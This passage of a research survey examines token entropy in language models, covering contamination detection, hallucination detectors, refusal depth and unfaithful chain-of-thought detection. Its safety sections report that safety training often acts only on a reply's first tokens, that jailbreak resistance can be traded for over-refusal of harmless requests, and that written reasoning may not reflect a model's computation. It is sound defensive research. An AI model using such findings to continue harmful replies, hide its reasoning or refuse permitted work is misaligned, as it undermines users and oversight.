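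To test the method, Tao and colleagues put half the questions from each of two AIME exams into a training set of about 46,000 maths problems. They also used two kinds of artificial logic puzzle, Knights & Knaves and SAT. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the average for DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct in the last column.

| Detector | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Knights & Knaves | SAT | Average | DeepSeek average |
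|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Min-K% | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Recall | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| CDD | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Entropy-Temp | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Entropy-Noise | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
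| Self-Critique | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Recall measures how a text's log-probability changes when unfamiliar text comes before it, and CDD measures how similar repeated samples are. Tao and colleagues adapted these into Entropy-Noise and Entropy-Temp, which compare entropies instead. All the detectors score the model's responses, since reinforcement learning doesn't train on the wording of the question.

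Self-Critique had the best average for both models, while perplexity and the Min-K% methods did little better than guessing. But an AUROC of 0.70 is too low to establish that a model trained on a particular question. The AIME figures are also imprecise because each comes from comparing 15 questions used in training with 15 others, which gives a standard error of about 0.09 for an AUROC of 0.72.

The signal was weaker in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, where the AUROC on Knights & Knaves was 0.60 or 0.61 with each of three training algorithms. The method hardly needs the full distribution. On AIME 2025, the AUROC was 0.702 with only the three most likely tokens at each position, compared with 0.716 with the top 50.

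### LaRA and internal representations

In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) object to using the model's output probabilities at all. They argue that these probabilities are often poorly calibrated, and that reinforcement learning rewards whole attempts rather than the probabilities of individual tokens. Their detector uses the model's activations instead.

LaRA blanks out key information in a question and measures how far the model's activations move. It does the same for similar questions, then checks whether the activations for the original question move unusually far and whether they move in the same direction as those for the others. It also measures how much the activations vary when the blanked question is reworded. Gwak and colleagues expect the activations for a memorised question to change a lot when information is missing but very little when the wording changes. The final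 score averages these measures over all layers, relative to questions known to be clean.

The table gives AUROCs for three released models whose RL training data is public.

| Detector | Eurus | LIMR | Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Self-Critique | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| LaRA | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Self-Critique and LaRA combined | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Self-Critique was better than LaRA on Eurus but no better than guessing on the other two models. Still, the results give little reason to abandon output probabilities, because LaRA averages 0.66 over the three models and plain perplexity 0.63, a small difference when each figure comes from only 30 trained and 30 untrained questions. At a 5% false alarm rate, LaRA detected 46% of the trained questions for LIMR, 19% for Eurus and 4% for Olmo.

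The comparison also has a flaw like the Wikipedia test's. The trained questions come from each model's own training set, while the untrained ones all come from AIME 2026, so a detector could seem to detect contamination when it is only responding to differences in style or difficulty. Tao and colleagues avoided this for AIME by splitting each exam in half. LaRA also needs access to a model's activations, which rules out most commercial models, whereas Self-Critique needs only the top few token probabilities.

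### Memorised tokens in reasoning

Memorisation can also affect individual steps of a solution that is new as a whole. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, tested whether it leads to errors. Their method, STIM, uses counts from the training data instead of entropy. It compares how the model ranks the 20 most likely tokens at a position with how often each one follows the preceding words in the training data. A rank correlation near 1 suggests the model is following a familiar phrase. Two similar scores measure the influence of words in the question and of earlier parts of the answer.

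In one example, a model asked to count how often "pitanga" appeared in a list wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The correlation was 0.81 with the immediately preceding words, 0.24 with earlier parts of the answer and 0.03 with the question. This suggests that the model chose "5" because it often follows "appearing".

Li and colleagues applied this to the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on maths problems, formulas, counting and capitalisation. They took the first faulty step in each wrong solution and had GPT-4o mark the wrong tokens in it. The immediately preceding words had the highest of the three scores for 44% to 67% of wrong tokens, depending on the task. One of the three scores has to be highest even when all are low, so memorisation did not necessarily cause that many of the errors.

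A better test is whether the scores identify the wrong tokens. The highest-scoring token in a faulty step was wrong 31.2% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a random token. For maths problems, the figures were 45.5% and 15.8%. The three highest-scoring tokens included a wrong one in 56.6% of cases, compared with 38.4% for three random tokens. Errors are more common among tokens that look memorised, but most of the highest-scoring tokens aren't wrong.

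Familiar patterns also help models get answers right. On ordinary problems, correct steps had higher memorisation scores than wrong ones. Li and colleagues then changed the problems to use rarer numbers or formats, which cut accuracy on the maths problems from 82.0% to 25.6%. On the changed problems, wrong steps had the higher scores. The model may be falling back on common phrases that no longer fit the problem.

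Token entropy couldn't replace these scores, because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the candidates. Raising the temperature would increase the entropy at a position without changing its STIM score. The same familiar phrase can therefore guide the model where it is nearly certain or where several tokens are plausible.

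## Entropy as a sign of hallucination

Token entropy tends to be low in memorised text, and it should be higher where a language model lacks a fact but still has to write something. If its training data mentioned a minor painter but not her birthplace, the model may give several towns similar probabilities, so entropy is high where the town's name begins. Many detectors use high entropy to look for hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements.

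Entropy also rises when a model can word the same answer in several ways. Farquhar and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model which sector of construction includes refineries and power plants. It named the industrial sector every time, but in different words. The entropy over whole sentences was therefore high, which wrongly suggested a hallucination.

### Semantic entropy

In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers that imply each other and measures the entropy across the groups. Farquhar and colleagues tested it widely a year later. They aimed to detect confabulations, a type of hallucination in which the wrong answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. If six of ten answers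 name G12C and four name G12D, the semantic entropy is 0.673 nats.

Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and task. The average was 0.691 for ordinary entropy over whole answers, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across three model families, all now old, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

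The grouping step can also cause errors. Asked when a television service launched, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these answers into separate groups and flagged a correct answer. Longer texts need extra steps because two biographies of the same person rarely imply each other. Farquhar and colleagues split these texts into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question.

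Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model makes every time, as Farquhar said in a University of Oxford press release (2024). The table shows what the two kinds of entropy would be in three simple cases, assuming that each answer starts with a different token.

| What the model would write | Token entropy (nats) | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer, in two equally likely wordings | 0.693 | 0 |
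| One of four towns, all equally likely | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| A common misconception 99% of the time, the right answer 1% | 0.056 | 0.056 |

Token entropy gives a false alarm in the first case. Both measures detect the guess in the second case but miss the misconception in the third.

### Later comparisons of detectors

The way researchers graded answers inflated some early results for hallucination detectors. A common grading method, ROUGE, counts an answer as right if it shares enough words with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE with grading by GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human graders far better. Switching from ROUGE to GPT-4o-mini lowered the AUROC of perplexity on Mistral-7B's answers to one set of questions from 0.852 to 0.584, and that of semantic entropy from 0.836 to 0.729.

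The study also found that simple statistics of answer length could match or beat more sophisticated detectors. ROUGE probably contributes to this, since a long correct answer shares only a small fraction of its words with a short reference and so gets a low score. A detector that responds to length will then match these faulty grades.

Semantic entropy still did best of the six detectors under the better grading, with an average AUROC of 0.760 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.712 for Mistral-7B. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), it scored 0.760 on biomedical questions and 0.702 on medical ones. It beat two probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's activations at a given layer. The better probe scored 0.723 and 0.659.

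*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, reports much less favourable results. It ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets with the same generated answers and the same grading by GPT-4o-mini. The table shows average AUROCs for question answering.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
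| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| The model's judgement of its own answer | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| SAPLMA (hidden states, trained on graded answers) | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |
| MIND (hidden states, trained without grades) | 0.775 | 0.784 | 0.754 | 0.783 |
| CCS (hidden states, trained on contrasting pairs) | 0.555 | 0.538 | 0.582 | 0.617 |

Semantic entropy did worse here than perplexity, which needs only one answer. On maths problems it scored between 0.51 and 0.62. Long solutions to the same problem rarely imply each other sentence by sentence, so nearly every sample may have ended up in its own group. Li and colleagues also sampled five answers per question instead of ten. Their question sets include multiple choice and passages to extract answers from, where rewording is less of a problem.

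One result suggests that this benchmark underrates semantic entropy. SEP, a probe trained to predict semantic entropy from hidden states, scored 0.810 for Llama-3.1-8B, while semantic entropy itself scored 0.625. Earlier work had found SEP slightly worse than semantic entropy. The safest reading is that semantic entropy works reasonably well for short factual answers and poorly for many other kinds of output.

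### Detectors that read hidden states

The best detectors in *OpenHalDet* read hidden states, but CCS shows that access to them isn't enough. Training matters too. SAPLMA was trained on graded answers from the same dataset it was tested on, whereas semantic entropy needs no training. When Farquhar and colleagues trained their hidden-state classifier on one dataset and tested it on another, its accuracy fell.

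Probes have a clearer advantage in long answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model writes them. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, labelled each name, date and citation as supported or not. For Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, or 0.90 when training also adjusted the model slightly. A version of semantic entropy for long text reached 0.71, and token entropy also did far worse than the probes.

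The labels are imperfect. A human checker agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels, and in a test with planted errors, the labelling procedure found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. Since the same procedure produced the training and test labels, some of the probes' lead could come from learning the procedure's systematic errors. However, the probes also detected wrong answers to maths problems, which they had not been trained on, and probes trained on one model worked on text from others. Obeso and colleagues found that training on long answers carried over to short ones, but not the reverse.

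Very high scores for probes call for caution. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.997 on the HaluEval question set, where detectors based on repeated sampling did no better than guessing. HaluEval supplies ready-made hallucinated answers, so a probe can recognise their style. Detectors that sample new answers get no information about who wrote the supplied ones. On TruthfulQA, the hardest of the study's four benchmarks, the probes scored between 0.904 and 0.925 at the best layer.

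### Entropy at the commitment step

If hallucinations come from indecision about a fact, entropy should separate right from wrong answers at the commitment step, where the model begins to state its answer. In "The capital of France is Paris", this step is the position of "Paris". Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, using 500 full-sentence answers by Qwen3.5-9B.

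Entropy peaked at the commitment step for both right and wrong answers. Wrong answers had higher average entropy at every position around it, but at the step itself the two groups overlapped heavily (p = 0.055). The highest-entropy position in an answer was the commitment step in only 20% of cases, and within one token of it in 32%. A detector that uses an answer's peak entropy will therefore often measure uncertainty about something else, such as how to begin the sentence.

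Yeom and colleagues also measured the probability the model gave the right answer at the commitment step. They report an average of 0.92 when the model answered correctly and 0.77 when it didn't, which would mean the model nearly always had the right answer available. But in an appendix they describe the probability as close to zero throughout the wrong answers. The finding for long answers is therefore unsettled, and the case for it depends on the much larger test with short answers.

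### Probability on the right answer

In the short-answer test, each model answered 3,000 trivia and search questions, always choosing the most likely next token. Instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests, usually start with the answer, so the commitment step is the first token. Yeom and colleagues listed every accepted name for the right answer and added up the probabilities of their first tokens. If the total was at least 0.2 and the model answered wrongly, they counted the answer as a commitment failure.

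In the main example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gives a total probability of 50.1% to tokens that begin an accepted form of this answer, including "Saint" (24.4%), "C" (13.1%) and "St" (11.5%). But it writes "Mos", the start of a different answer, because that token has a probability of 31.2%, higher than any one of the accepted tokens.

The choice among the three spellings accounts for 0.51 nats of the entropy at this position, which grouping them would remove. The entropy would remain high because the model would still split its probability between the cathedral and its rival. Entropy would correctly flag this error, and repeated sampling might recover the right answer.

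The next table gives the results for the instruction-tuned models. The last column counts only failures like the Saint Basil example, where the first token already belongs to a different answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Commitment failures, share of wrong answers | Wrong from the first token, share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 8.3% | 16% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 11.0% | 17% | 3.6% |
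| Qwen3.5-4B | 24.6% | 26% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29.4% | 32% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 36.4% | 41% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.8% | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.4% | 28% | 7.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8% | 33% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 44.7% | 47% | 10.2% |

The share of errors that are commitment failures rises from 16% to 47% with model size. The number of commitment failures also rises, from 401 to 780 of the 3,000 questions for Llama, so the share isn't rising only because larger models make fewer errors of other kinds.

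The models may not have had the right answer in all these cases. In about 80% of them, the first token matched the right answer and the model went wrong later. If the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Lambert", the probability of "Adam" may have reflected Lambert from the start. If "The Beatles" is an accepted name, even the probability of "The" would count toward the right answer. The study also marks an answer as wrong if it contains none of the accepted names, so some of these failures may be correct answers in unlisted wording. The 3% to 10% in the last column are better evidence that a model gave the right answer some probability but produced another, though even there other names can share the first tokens.

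Those clearer cases are not confident errors as measured by entropy. The right answer has a probability of at least 0.2, so the wrong token has at most 0.8 and the entropy is at least 0.500 nats. The errors that entropy misses must be among the other cases, where the model gave the right answer little probability or started with a token that fits both answers.

Yeom and colleagues argue that the spread of probability over spellings separates these failures from correct answers. In Qwen3.5-9B, the likeliest spelling of the right answer averaged 0.26 in the failures and 0.78 in the comparison group of correct answers. But the total probability on the right answer differed about as much, at about 0.26 and 0.79, so the two groups weren't well matched. Most of the difference in the likeliest spelling therefore comes from the right answer's total probability, and little comes from how the model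 divided it among spellings.

Split spellings mainly affect small models and base models, which have not had instruction tuning. In the median failure of this kind in the 72-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen model, one spelling held 99.9% of the right answer's probability, and the wrong token was 1.65 times as likely as all the right spellings together. When Yeom and colleagues grouped spellings before choosing a token, they fixed about 6% of these failures in the two largest base models and about 2% in their instruction-tuned versions.

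### How instruction tuning sharpens answers

Instruction tuning raises the probability a model gives its first token, whether or not that token is right. Among failures that start with a wrong token, that token's average probability rose with model size in instruction-tuned models, from 0.31 to 0.57 for Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.49 for Llama, but stayed around 0.3 in base models.

The share of commitment failures rises with size in base Llama models too, from 18% to 40%. The smaller Qwen base models are hard to compare because they often begin their answers with a line break. How the two kinds of model compare depends on the minimum probability at which a model counts as having the right answer.

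| Minimum probability on the right answer | Qwen2.5-72B, base | Qwen2.5-72B, tuned | Llama-3.1-70B, base | Llama-3.1-70B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54.9% | 44.3% | 55.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.2 | 41.8% | 40.7% | 39.5% | 47.0% |
| 0.3 | 34.4% | 38.1% | 27.0% | 42.0% |
| 0.4 | 27.4% | 35.6% | 20.2% | 37.4% |

The base models have more failures at the lowest minimum and fewer at the highest. Sharpening should have this effect because it moves middling first-token probabilities towards either zero or one.

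Sharpening seems to make errors harder to detect from token probabilities. Using the probability of the written token to detect wrong answers gave an AUROC of 0.812 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.740 for the tuned version. For Qwen2.5-72B the figures were 0.776 and 0.705, and the base version also had the higher AUROC in the other three Llama pairs. If tuning sharpened every answer by the same rule, the ranking of answers and the AUROC would hardly change. The drop suggests that tuning raised the probability of some wrong answers above that of some right ones. The base and tuned models also get different questions wrong, which could account for part of the drop.

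### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors that don't come from missing knowledge. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts. They then put a short text, such as a child's request for help with a school project, before each question and collected the cases where the model's answer became wrong.

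One study measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, the margin between the top two tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, it used the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones, with equal numbers of both. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers fell on the certain side of the threshold. For the base Mistral-7B, about 20% of wrong answers had a first-token probability above 0.5. For the instruction-tuned version, about 20% were above 0.9, which agrees with the sharpening that Yeom and colleagues measured.

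Any imperfect detector misses some errors, so these shares alone don't show that confident errors are a special kind. To check, Simhi and colleagues compared the confident errors made under two different introductory texts. For tuned Mistral on trivia questions, the two sets overlapped by 36%, compared with 8% for random sets of errors of the same size, so confident errors recur on the same questions more often than chance would predict.

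Confident errors were rare overall. With the child's introduction, base Mistral gave 691 wrong answers and 18,916 right ones to trivia questions it had already answered correctly, so 20% of the wrong answers is about 0.7% of all answers. Some of the confident errors may actually be correct answers. In one printed example, "species richness" is marked wrong as the answer to a question about the number of species in an area, although it is the standard term. Others are real mistakes. When asked who published a Harry Potter book, tuned Mistral answered J.K. Rowling with a probability of 0.99 and a semantic entropy of practically zero.

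### Errors in reasoning

Yu and colleagues found that failed attempts at maths problems have higher average entropy than successful ones, but an average doesn't show whether entropy is high at the mistake itself. In *Beyond the Fork*, Cui (2025) looked for low-entropy mistakes by comparing a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with a stronger one on hard maths problems. Tokens where the small model was certain and the stronger one disagreed were more common in wrong solutions. But the highest-scoring tokens were largely formatting marks and openings such as "To" and "First", so many of the disagreements may be about style.

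*Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured entropy at known mistakes in seven tasks with many simple steps, such as tracking a coin through 50 possible flips. In these tasks, a program can identify the correct next token. The table gives the range of average entropies across the seven tasks.

| Model | Correct tokens (nats) | Wrong tokens (nats) |
|---|---|---|
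| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.000–0.035 | 0.073–0.241 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.005–0.152 | 0.348–0.694 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.000–0.015 | 0.139–0.266 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.000–0.021 | 0.000–0.382 |

Entropy was higher at mistakes than at correct steps in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The exception was Qwen3-8B joining the last letters of words, where entropy was 0.000 nats at both. This is good evidence that mistakes in routine steps come with higher entropy.

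The increase is small in absolute terms, however. Wrong tokens typically average about 0.2 nats, the entropy of a 95/5 split, and only one of the 28 averages exceeds the 0.672 nats that Wang and colleagues used as the cutoff for their top 20% of tokens. A filter with that cutoff would probably miss most of these mistakes. A lower cutoff would catch more but would also flag many harmless choices of wording.

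Li and colleagues also used entropy to trigger corrections. When entropy exceeded a fixed threshold, their method switched off attention heads that tend to promote wrong tokens and let the model predict again. Average accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 41.7% to 48.5%. When they instead gave the method the exact locations of the mistakes, accuracy rose to 61.3%. Across the four models, the entropy trigger achieved 29% to 54% of the gain from perfect detection.

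## Entropy in refusals and other safety behaviour

Hallucination detectors flag high entropy, whereas research on refusals mostly concerns low entropy. When a chat model refuses a harmful request, it usually uses a stock phrase, which it predicts with near certainty from the first token. Some researchers treat this certainty as a sign of safety, while others intervene when a model is certain.

### Why the first tokens matter

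In *SDialog* (2025), Llama-3-8B-Instruct gives the opening token "I" an average probability of 0.95 on harmful requests, because most of its refusals start that way. On harmless requests, the most likely opening token, "Here", averages only 0.26. Both figures are averages over many requests, so the lower one may partly reflect different openings for different requests.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, showed how much a model's safety depends on the opening words of its reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to a set of harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which has no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the same instructions. When the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", that figure fell to 2.1%, because the base model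 had already learned from ordinary text what follows such a phrase.

Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by changing only the opening of a reply, and Qi and colleagues found that it largely did so. Along harmful replies, the next-token distributions of the chat and base models differed far more at the first few tokens than later. One reason is that people rarely write training examples that begin harmfully and then refuse. Another is that a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces harmful continuations for reinforcement learning to penalise.

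Newer models show the same weakness. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) measured how often models refuse once a harmful reply is under way, and found that Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. In open models, the researchers also inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through a reply and trained a simple classifier on the activations there. It separated harmful from harmless text with over 99.5% accuracy. A next-token distribution can therefore favour a harmful continuation even when the activations contain clear evidence of harm.

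Safety training can also affect tokens later in the reply. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of training suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains models to assess a request before deciding, and the effect of training peaks near the token that states the decision. First-token entropy would carry little information about such a model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that the evidence for shallow safety training comes from selected models and doesn't show that safety as a whole is just an added filter.

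### Stock openings and false refusals

Low entropy at the first token may only mean that the opening is a fixed phrase. Kim and Kim (2026) tested this in *Refuse without Refusal* by training base models on replies to the same 256 harmful requests in different formats. Replies in one format began with a stock refusal and then gave reasons, while replies in another gave only the reasons. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

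| | Stock refusal, then reasons | Reasons only |
|---|---|---|
| First-token entropy, harmful requests | 0.04 | 1.11 |
| First-token entropy, harmless requests that sound harmful | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| First-token entropy, ordinary requests | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Compliance with harmful requests, two test sets | 2% and 2% | 2% and 6% |
| Compliance with harmless requests that sound harmful | 39% | 71% |

The version with high first-token entropy was about as safe and refused far fewer harmless requests. The other three models, from the Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families, showed the same pattern. Even a neutral fixed opening made the Llama model refuse harmless requests. When every explanation in the safety data began with "Thank you for asking!", it answered only 44% of those that sound harmful.

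This is good evidence that low first-token entropy isn't necessary for safety, at least in models of up to 9 billion parameters. It also casts doubt on first-token entropy as a measure of safety. *Adaptive and Explicit safe* (2026) treats near-zero first-token entropy as a sign of deep alignment in reasoning models, but a model that always starts its responses the same way would also have near-zero entropy.

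### Low entropy as a reward

*Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) averaged token entropy over whole replies to 1,000 requests worded to get around safety training. Refusals had low entropy from the first token onwards, while harmful replies had higher and more variable entropy throughout. The researchers then trained models by rewarding low entropy. The last two columns of the table show the share of attacks that each model resisted before and after this training, averaged over 20 types of attack.

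| Model | Entropy of refusals | Entropy of harmful replies | Resisted before | Resisted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 84.3% | 99.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 95.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 84.7% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 82.8% | 99.9% |

Refusals and harmful replies differ clearly in average entropy, but the two groups overlap. The study's statistics imply that, with equal numbers of each, the best single entropy cutoff would sort only 65% to 78% of them correctly, depending on the model.

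Refusals may have lower entropy than harmful replies because they are formulaic, whereas a harmful reply has to supply content and so leaves more choices open. This explanation is simpler than Shen and colleagues' conclusion that models "know" when to refuse. Ordinary helpful replies would probably have higher entropy than refusals too, but Shen and colleagues compared only replies to attacks.

The reward for a reply is the negative of its average token entropy. The model writes four replies to each prompt, and their advantages are computed as in GRPO. Suppose two refusals average 0.4 and 0.5 nats and two harmful replies average 1.1 and 1.2. The advantages are +1.13 and +0.85 for the refusals and −0.85 and −1.13 for the harmful replies. Training therefore makes the refusals more likely, although nobody has labelled them as safe. A penalty also keeps the model close to its original version.

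The method needed about 15,000 prompts and 30 training steps. The prompts came from a safety dataset, so choosing them provided some supervision even without labels. The training hardly reduced ability, and MATH-500 scores changed by between −0.8 and +2.2 points. Models given ordinary training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies also resisted 96.0% to 98.2% of attacks, but their conversation scores fell. Against attacks that adapt to the model under test, the lowest result for the entropy reward was 71%, well below the figure of over 89% in the paper's abstract.

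Control runs show that the direction of the reward matters. For Llama-3.1-8B, rewarding high entropy lowered resistance from 84.3% to 72.1%, while random rewards left it almost unchanged at 85.2%. Minimising perplexity, another measure of confidence, raised resistance to 98.7%. This is nearly as good as minimising entropy, so the effect is not specific to entropy.

The main drawback is over-refusal. Shen and colleagues stopped training at 30 steps because more steps added little safety and made the models more likely to refuse harmless requests. Mathematics scores also began to fall as the models became more cautious. With a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model, resistance reached 99.7%, but a general reasoning score fell by 5.6 points and a coding score by 3.7.

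The evaluation has no set of harmless requests that sound harmful, so it is hard to judge how large this drawback is at 30 steps. This gap is serious because Kim and Kim found that predictable openings increase false refusals, and a reward for low entropy favours such openings. The reward also does not distinguish confident refusal from confident compliance. If all four replies comply, it favours the most predictable one. This is an example of the wider risk described in *DE-Venus* (2026), that an overconfident model reinforces its own errors.

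### Low entropy as the moment to intervene

Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, use low entropy in nearly the opposite way. Their method, SafeRemind, watches a reasoning model's chain of thought as the model writes it:

1. At each line break, the software computes the entropy of the next token.
2. If the entropy is below 0.5, it inserts a fixed reminder that asks whether the request is harmful, lists categories of harm and tells the model to refuse if any of them applies.
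3. The model continues reasoning with the reminder in its text. By default, the software inserts the reminder at most once.

The idea came from an analysis of 87 responses to harmful requests by a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4.1 labelled each paragraph of the model's reasoning. Paragraphs in which the model questioned whether the request was safe made up 15% of the reasoning behind safe answers and 4% of the reasoning behind unsafe ones. Entropy just before these paragraphs averaged 1.296, lower than the averages of 1.451 to 1.549 before other kinds of paragraph.

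Kim and colleagues infer that a drop in entropy marks "decision-locking", the point where the model's course is set, and that a reminder there may change that course. The evidence is weak. The difference is small (p = 0.032), and paragraphs from the same response aren't independent, which probably makes the p-value too low. The 0.5 trigger is also far below the 1.296 average that inspired it. The first token after a line break is often a connective, so low entropy there may only mean that the opening word is predictable.

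The method clearly improved safety. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, rated the 7B model's answers safe on 53.0% of JailbreakBench requests without the reminder and 90.0% with it. On HarmBench, the figure rose from 45.0% to 90.5%. Across four kinds of adversarial wording, the range rose from 44–68% to 88–97%. For QwQ-32B, the figure on JailbreakBench rose from 93% to 99%.

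Refusals of harmless requests rose from 11 out of 250 (4.4%) to 48 (19.2%). Kim and colleagues call this a trade-off and note that some of these requests concern sensitive topics. They also compared the entropy trigger with reminders that are always present.

| Reminder | Safe answers, JailbreakBench | Harmless requests refused | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 4.4% | 88.4% |
| Always, in the prompt | 86.0% | 29.2% | 63.2% |
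| Always, in the reasoning | 100.0% | 31.6% | 79.6% |
| Always, in the answer | 99.0% | 23.6% | 74.4% |
| When entropy falls below 0.5 | 90.0% | 19.2% | 86.2% |

The trigger preserves much more mathematical ability than the permanent reminders do and causes fewer false refusals, but reminders in the reasoning or the answer gave safer results. A reminder that appears less often should do less harm however it is timed, so a fair test would compare the trigger with reminders inserted equally often at random line breaks. The study's comparison of insertion points doesn't include this baseline. Raising the entropy threshold increased false refusals to 27.2%, and allowing four reminders increased safe answers to 97.0% and false refusals to 24.4%.

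### Why the two readings differ

The two studies measure different things. Shen and colleagues average entropy over finished replies from chat models, whose safety training has made refusals highly predictable, so a low-entropy reply in their sample is usually a refusal. Kim and colleagues measure entropy at single positions inside the reasoning of models that comply with many harmful requests. Low entropy there means that the earlier text has largely settled how the model will continue, whether with a refusal or a harmful plan.

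In both cases, low entropy shows that the model is committed, but not what it is committed to. Kim and colleagues likewise write that they don't take a drop in entropy as a sign of "inherent unsafeness". The reward depends on the assumption that earlier training made refusals the confident option. The reminder doesn't need that assumption, because it is a written question about harm that the model answers itself. This may also explain why the reminder works despite the weak evidence for its trigger.

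### Detecting unfaithful reasoning

A chain of thought is unfaithful if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, for example if the model computed the answer first and then wrote a justification. This matters for safety because people may rely on the reasoning to check what a model is doing. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) looks for unfaithful reasoning by comparing the written text with the model's internal computation. Tracing that computation for every token takes too much memory, so the paper's method, CIE-Scorer, first selects a few tokens in each sentence.

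The first step drops the tokens with the lowest entropy. The cutoff is relative to the sentence, so even a sentence that the model wrote with near-certainty keeps some tokens. The second step replaces each remaining token with an alternative, lets the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measures how much the meaning and the model's later predictions change. This gives a necessity score N. The final importance of a token is

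I = N × (1 + βH)

where H is its entropy, N and H both run from 0 to 1 after rescaling, and β sets how much entropy counts. A token with zero necessity gets zero importance however high its entropy is, which removes connectives that make no difference.

CIE-Scorer then traces which internal features contributed to the selected tokens. It builds one graph from these traces and another from the written sentences, and flags the reasoning as unfaithful if the graphs differ too much. An ablation separates the effects of the two selection steps. The table averages the results over four sets of questions because the paper labels two of the sets differently in its main results and its ablation.

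| Token selection | Average accuracy | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy and necessity | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| Necessity only | 69.0% | 62.3% |
| Entropy only | 65.5% | 58.1% |

Entropy alone does worst, but adding it to the necessity test still helps. It seems useful as a filter but poor as the final criterion, which agrees with the swapping experiments on reasoning. The ablation doesn't include a random selection of tokens, so it can't show how much of the 65.5% comes from entropy. For comparison, a language model that judged only the written reasoning averaged 64.5%. All these results come from one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

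### Untested cases

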